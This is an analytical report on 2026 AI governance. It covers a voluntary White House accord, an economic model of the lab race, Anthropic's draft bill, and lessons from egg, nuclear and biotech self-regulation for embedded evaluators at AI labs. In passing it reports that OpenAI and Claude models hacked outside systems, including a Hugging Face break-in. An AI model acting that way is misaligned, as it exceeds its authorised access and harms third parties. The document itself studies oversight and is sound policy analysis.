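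The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord in some form, or had previously promised to take them, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to put so much faith in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report, which Basu (2026) mentions in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, gave critics more reason for doubt.

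The signatories and the government disagreed about what the accord was for. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. On 15 October it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents to the government, and that one of the leaders would build a reporting system. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

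In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

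The accord probably did not replace a strict law, because Trump did not intend to support one. Earlier on the day he signed it, he promised that the government would not limit AI development or back calls for guardrails. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, a weak threat of regulation produces a weak offer, and the accord fits that description. It could still do harm later if members of Congress who would have voted for a stronger law decide that the problem is under control. The December deadlines are some evidence against this, since the government later asked for more detail.

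The accord also improves on the early version of Responsible Care by requiring outside auditors. But companies do not have to publish the auditors' findings, and nobody can expel or fine a company that ignores them.

### What the accord would do to the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies an economic model to the accord. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, the labs that reach the end of the period earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

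Delay gives safety researchers more time, and Gan measures its benefit by how much one more month reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the period. A lab accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan sets the number of labs, *N*, at three and the monthly discount rate, *r*, at 0.25%. κ, which measures how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, is 7.5% a month, and π, the prize's share of the industry's final value, is one half. A racing lab therefore demands a reduction in danger of 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, for each month it waits. If one rule slowed all the labs together, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because none would lose ground to a rival and together they would count the whole danger, whereas a racing lab counts only its own third.

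The accord doesn't limit how much computing power a lab uses for capabilities, so the figure stays at 8.3% and labs race as before. The table compares the accord with other policies, assuming that unrestrained racing takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

| Policy | Computing power spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Audits that raise safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power | 75% | 54% |
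| One lab slows almost to a stop and its rivals respond | 35% at the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by up to 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Audits could reduce the danger a good deal if they made labs do much more safety research, but the labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster. Gan also considers audits that make safety research more productive. If it became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their old speed. But labs would speed up, which would raise the risk to 66% and undo about a quarter of the improvement.

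The conclusion that the accord won't slow the race follows almost directly from the assumption that audits affect only safety research. A real auditor might find a failure serious enough for a board to hold back a model, and Gan notes that the model doesn't measure how well such oversight works. The 75% figure is an illustrative judgment by the AI Futures Project. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. The best common rule would stretch the takeoff to 69 months with hardly any capability research, far beyond anything the labs have proposed.

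Apart from a common rule, the only policy in the model that slows labs to the coordinated pace is having every lab publish all its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so none would have a reason to race. Real labs would publish late or keep some findings back, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish, which Gan leaves out. The result still goes against the usual worry that openness speeds up a race.

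### Anthropic's draft bill

The accord left legislation for later, but Anthropic was already circulating a bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and some state laws would have been overridden.

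Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described it as a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

A weak federal law is more dangerous than a weak promise if it overrides state laws. State legislatures can still act after a promise is broken, but not after a federal law takes the subject away from them, and Congress may not return to the matter for years. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

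Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, cited the draft to argue that Anthropic's conduct did not match its reputation for caution. He also cited the weakened scaling policy, a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally, and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for Claude models' hacking of outsiders. He further pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on automating AI research.

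In his reply, Amodei described the spending and the computing deals as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological weapons and the decision to hold back Mythos. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, than the one that passed.

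Mowshowitz agreed that many of those choices had large downsides, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. We can't tell from the exchange why Anthropic wrote the draft as it did. A company may propose a weak bill because it wants one, or because it thinks nothing stronger can pass under a president who opposes new rules. The second explanation would be easier to believe if the draft had left the states free to do more.

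### The charge of regulatory capture

In November, Amodei proposed stricter legislation for frontier labs. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs, and would let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. According to Axios, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses rules to protect itself from competition. He had already made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, before Amodei proposed this plan.

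The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Regulation can favor large companies through fixed costs, for example. If complying with a law cost every lab $50 million a year, Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in a single quarter, would spend less than 0.1% of its annual revenue at that rate. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half. A law can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. SB 53, for instance, applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

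Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting rules strict enough to keep competitors out, while safety advocates accused it of wanting rules too weak to restrain Anthropic itself. Both could be right about a law that required expensive paperwork from everyone but let the government stop almost nothing. The November plan looks less like such a law than the October draft does, because the government could block risky training, including Anthropic's. A 60-to-90-day wait would also burden the labs with the strongest models most.

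Labs may also sincerely want common rules because they would profit from them. A shared standard raised both companies' profits in the weak-regulation model, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race model gave a similar result.

In Gan's model, the common rule with no limit on delay more than triples the labs' expected joint value, which is proportional to the chance of surviving multiplied by a discount for the time taken. This product is 0.25 × 0.96, or 0.24, with racing and 0.94 × 0.84, or 0.79, under the rule. If the danger from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the gain from the best common rule shrinks to about a fifth. Executives who think the danger is small therefore have much less commercial reason to want the rule, even if it would still benefit the public.

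A lab in this position would ask for a law and refuse to slow down much on its own, which is roughly what Anthropic did in 2026. A lab that wanted only good publicity would do the same, so the details of the law it asks for are better evidence of its motives. A lab that wants a real common rule should accept one that outsiders can enforce against it, and has little to gain from a ban on stricter state laws. Even a sincere lab will prefer a version that suits its own lead, products and customers, so legislators who treat its draft as the strongest rule the industry can bear may settle for less than they could get.

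## Pressure that changed what companies did

Companies often respond to pressure with vague promises, but they have also made and kept some specific ones. The clearest examples come from egg farming and nuclear power. AI labs have conceded a few demands since 2024, mostly ones that required little sacrifice.

### Cage-free eggs

In the mid-2010s, most American egg farmers kept hens in wire cages that gave each bird less floor space than a sheet of paper. Animal welfare groups asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date, often 2025. They usually approached a company privately first. If it refused, they organised protests and ran advertisements that named it. Once it agreed, they moved on to its competitors.

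McDonald's agreed in September 2015 to switch to cage-free eggs, and dozens of other companies followed within months. Lewis Bollard, who ran farm animal grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, reported in 2023 that almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free, 88% of those that had promised to do so by the end of 2022.

That figure counts companies rather than eggs, so a small bakery chain has the same weight as a supermarket. Campaigners relied mostly on companies' own reports. The figure also excludes promises with later deadlines, including those of the largest American supermarkets, which have done worse. Walmart, which had made its 2025 goal depend on supply, price and customer demand, fell far behind. Kroger replaced its original goal with one of about 70% by 2030.

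Even so, the share of American hens living outside cages rose from roughly 10% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024. Laws restricting cages in about ten states explain some of the increase.

Companies could meet the demand only by changing what they bought, and an inspector can see whether a barn has cages. The cost was modest because companies paid somewhat more for just one ingredient.

Campaigners even made a specific demand before anyone had settled the details. They wanted companies to use slower-growing breeds of chicken but didn't know which breeds were best, so they asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds an independent certifier approved after researchers at the University of Guelph had compared them.

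### Nuclear inspectors after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the problem. Little radiation escaped, but power companies saw that one company's accident could threaten them all. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran an American reactor joined.

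INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many team members work at other plants, so they know what to look for and can take good ideas home. The team watches the staff at work and grades the plant. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their rivals' plants performed. The industry's mutual insurer charges lower premiums to plants with better grades. INPO therefore had penalties from early on, unlike Responsible Care in the chemical industry.

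INPO also had a regulator behind it. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a harsh assessment of the company's management, and its two top executives left.

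The average American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one a year in the early 1990s. Nobody can say how much of the drop was due to INPO, because every operator joined it at the same time and the commission tightened its own rules in the same years.

Safety also paid for itself, because plants that avoid breakdowns sell more electricity. Partly for this reason, American reactors went from producing about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 to about 90% in 2002. An AI lab gains in the same way from making its models more reliable, but not from waiting to train the next one.

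### The Asilomar conference

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. There were no known violations over the next seven months.

In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw grants from institutions that broke them. It relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the dangers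 came to look smaller.

Asilomar is the best example of a whole field slowing down, but AI companies work under very different conditions. Most of the scientists worked at universities and depended on public grants, so one funder could enforce the rules. They wanted to publish their experiments, which made cheating hard to hide. Nobody was yet selling a product made with the technique. Genentech, the first company to build its business on it, started in April 1976. The guidelines did not legally bind private firms. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that such a meeting would be harder to repeat because so many scientists now worked for companies.

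### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

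Sam Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. On 22 May, *Vox* published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within about a day, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

OpenAI could meet the demand by sending letters to former employees, who could check that it had done so by reading them. Current employees also had a strong personal interest in the outcome, since most of them held shares and would leave one day. Their interest probably made OpenAI decide sooner than bad publicity alone would have.

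The change spread to one rival, Anthropic. In July 2024, after questions on the forum LessWrong, a co-founder of the company acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

After the reversal, former OpenAI staff could criticise the company but still had to keep its secrets, so they could not publish much of the evidence. The reversal did not affect how fast OpenAI trained or released models, but it did make later pressure easier. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters estimated that Anthropic's training delay would achieve little.

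### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Yet Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. It called the release experimental, but made the model widely available within days.

Journalists and researchers complained. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and critics said it contained too little about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller technical report in June. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping them.

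Google launched its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 and published the model card the same day. It also published a separate report on severe risks that month. The criticism may have helped, but Google also knew that California would soon require such reports.

The dispute did not slow Google in the race, because it had already released the model. A demand that Google publish the card first could have delayed the launch, but only until the card was finished.

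### The demand for evaluators inside the labs

Outside groups had tested AI models for years before 2026. OpenAI had supported such tests since GPT-4, including tests of early versions before release. But evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before the public did.

The summer's accidents made that look inadequate. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that testing finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally. Some risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn from the model alone. Apollo wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

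Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to something close to this on 12 September 2026. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his pledge as a response to Anthropic's. Anthropic's commitment seems to have led OpenAI to make at least a promise, though the accidents had already put both companies under pressure.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time, that METR was understaffed, and that some of its employees had close social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. METR had disclosed the ties itself. It had also worried for years about giving labs credibility they hadn't earned, and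 had once written a post to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the labs.

### What the labs delivered

METR's team started work at Anthropic in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal. The table draws on Anthropic's announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

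| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Limited to agreed questions about training, testing and internal use | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the lab can keep out of reports | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, and any result about models used only inside OpenAI |

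Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about OpenAI's whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

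The groups also differ in independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. The consultancy Accenture will also evaluate models at Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators.

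OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors in September, including one that asked for time to fix problems before they are made public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense if a finding would help attackers. It also lets a company announce the repair along with the fault.

### The first results

METR had already used deep access to Anthropic to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the increase.

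METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator dependent on Anthropic would have had an easy reason to leave out the point about the threshold.

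However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from these assessments, a broader right than the one it announced for METR's embedded team. METR was allowed to say how the redactions affected its findings, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

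In late November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company refused to share the redacted material, even with the committee. In a letter to the chair, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". INPO also keeps its reports from the public, but insurers and the regulator can act on its findings, whereas nobody outside Anthropic has that power over METR's full findings.

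### Praise, criticism and partial progress

A campaign has to decide how to respond when a company makes some progress but not enough. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Tyler Johnston gives the example of Popeyes, a restaurant chain that promised better conditions for its chickens. The campaign group Mercy for Animals publicly commended it, although its suppliers probably still mistreated birds. Johnston thinks the praise showed other chains that they could escape criticism by moving ahead of their competitors. Demanding more straight away would have shown them that progress wouldn't spare them criticism.

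One of Johnston's critics defended the advertisements that quoted lab leaders on extinction. The critic argued that if those leaders believe AI could kill everyone within 20 years, the public should know, and will reasonably ask why they are building it. Johnston agreed that the public should know, but compared campaigning to a repeated game in which each side should cooperate for as long as the other does. The critic answered that campaigners believed labs had already stopped cooperating by building ever larger models.

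Another commenter doubted that there could be too much pressure, and pointed to evidence that radical activists make moderate ones more acceptable. Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people supported a moderate animal rights or climate group more after reading about a radical group that used disruptive tactics.

Johnston replied that the effect may not hold when radicals attack the moderate reform itself. In his experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam made the reform harder to win, even though it nearly halved the time hens spent suffering. The commenter withdrew the objection for such cases and concluded that campaigners should praise a small improvement, or say nothing about it, and then push harder.

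The best response depends on how strong the campaign is. Suppose a lab can take a first step at a cost of 20 or do everything its critics ask at a cost of 60. The table shows the lab's total cost, including the cost of any hostility, under three ways of campaigning.

| Cost of full hostility | Critics' response to the first step | Do nothing | First step | Everything | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
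| 50 | No relief | 50 | 70 | 60 | Nothing |
| 50 | Stop campaigning | 50 | 20 | 60 | First step |
| 50 | Ease off by 25 | 50 | 45 | 60 | First step |
| 70 | No relief | 70 | 90 | 60 | Everything |
| 70 | Stop campaigning | 70 | 20 | 60 | First step |
| 70 | Ease off by 25 | 70 | 65 | 60 | Everything |

A weak campaign gets nothing if it refuses to reward a company's first step, as Johnston fears, while a strong one misses out on further steps if it stops too early, as his critics fear. Easing the pressure just enough to make the first step worthwhile for the company gets the best available result in both cases. This is useful because campaigners seldom know in advance how strong they are.

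Different groups can also divide the work. Mercy for Animals and similar groups press companies publicly, while others negotiate with them as friendly experts. Mowshowitz took both roles in responding to OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators. He welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily, but said plainly that they did not meet Altman's commitment.

### Are the prizes in AI too large?

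Johnston has raised a more basic doubt about copying the egg campaigns. In his experience, a company mostly gives in when it expects a campaign to cost at least as much as meeting the demand. Switching to cage-free eggs had a known, limited cost, but a lab that falls behind in AI might lose far more than any campaign could cost it.

A fellow campaigner replied that the same fear makes labs vulnerable, because anything that sets them back a few months is a serious threat. Johnston became much less certain of his objection. The more labs stand to gain, the more they give up by taking precautions, but losing time or staff also hurts them more.

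Suppose each week of delay costs a lab $100 million. Publishing a safety report before launch takes two extra days and costs about $29 million, while a three-month pause costs $1.3 billion. A campaign that persuades some researchers to resign sets the lab back half a week, or $50 million. To avoid that loss, the lab would publish the report but would not pause. If a week of delay cost ten times as much, all three costs would grow tenfold and the lab would make the same choices.

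If a boycott, by contrast, costs the lab $50 million in sales however high the stakes, it can get the report today, but not once two days of delay cost $290 million. Higher stakes therefore weaken pressure from customers more than pressure from employees, at least if the employees who resign are hard to replace. If they join a less careful rival, the campaign may only move the danger to that rival.

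### Did any of this slow development?

In the Asilomar case, scientists put off some experiments for seven months and the most dangerous ones for longer. Nuclear operators ran their plants more carefully but also produced more electricity. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, so INPO, the safety body the industry set up after the accident, can't be the reason they built so few afterwards.

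None of the demands on AI labs has clearly slowed any of them down. OpenAI changed a contract and Google published a document. The evaluators can examine how Anthropic and OpenAI build their models but can't stop a training run. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

METR's finding could even have served as capability signalling, because it gave investors independent evidence that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, in the month the company went public. Nobody has measured whether that attracted any money. The finding also gave campaigners evidence for limits on using AI to build AI, and NPR reported new calls for such rules. If those calls succeed, the evaluators will have helped to slow development, which they have no power to do themselves.

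### What the successful demands had in common

| Case | How specific was the demand? | Could anyone check compliance? | Did rivals face it? | What did breaking the promise cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs | No eggs from caged hens by a set date | Yes, though often through companies' own reports | Yes, one after another | A renewed campaign |
| Nuclear inspections | Detailed operating standards | Yes, by inspectors from other plants | Every American operator | Higher premiums, and possibly a shutdown by the regulator |
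| Asilomar | A list of experiments to defer | Largely, once scientists published | The whole field | Reputation, and later public grants |
| Exit agreements | Remove one clause and release past signers | Yes, by former staff | Only partly | Bad publicity and possible lawsuits |
| Gemini model card | Publish a report at launch | Yes, on the day | Yes, but labs complied unevenly | Bad publicity; since January 2026, possible fines in California |
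| Evaluators inside labs | "Employee-like" access, which each lab interpreted differently | Partly, through the evaluators' own reports | Anthropic and OpenAI so far | Bad publicity |

In every case where the change was clear, the pressure included a specific demand that someone could check. "Employee-like" access is the vaguest phrase in the table, and it describes the promise that a lab most obviously failed to fulfill. A common standard would make a shortfall easier to prove. Transluce plans to report its working conditions against a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so campaigners could ask every lab to meet that standard, much as they asked food companies to accept a certifier's choice of breeds.

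Treating rivals equally mattered most where compliance was expensive. OpenAI lost no competitive advantage by dropping its exit clause on its own, but a supermarket that paid more for eggs had reason to want its competitors to pay more too. Similarly, in the models of mutual restraint, an AI lab loses least from slowing down when its rivals also slow down.

The successful cases don't show that these features are enough, because some failures shared them. The 2023 pause letter made a fairly specific demand of every lab, and none agreed. A pause would have been far more burdensome than producing a document, and labs faced almost no consequences for ignoring the letter. OpenAI promised a specific share of its computing power, 20%, but outsiders couldn't check whether it kept the promise. The AI Safety Index covers rival labs, but it combines many demands in one grade.

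The main weakness in the AI cases is that companies lose little by breaking a promise. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Nuclear operators, by contrast, paid more for insurance if they got poor grades, and a regulator could shut them down.

Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research is specific, and METR's team could check it from inside the company. But no rival has made the same promise, and Anthropic would lose only some of its reputation by breaking it.
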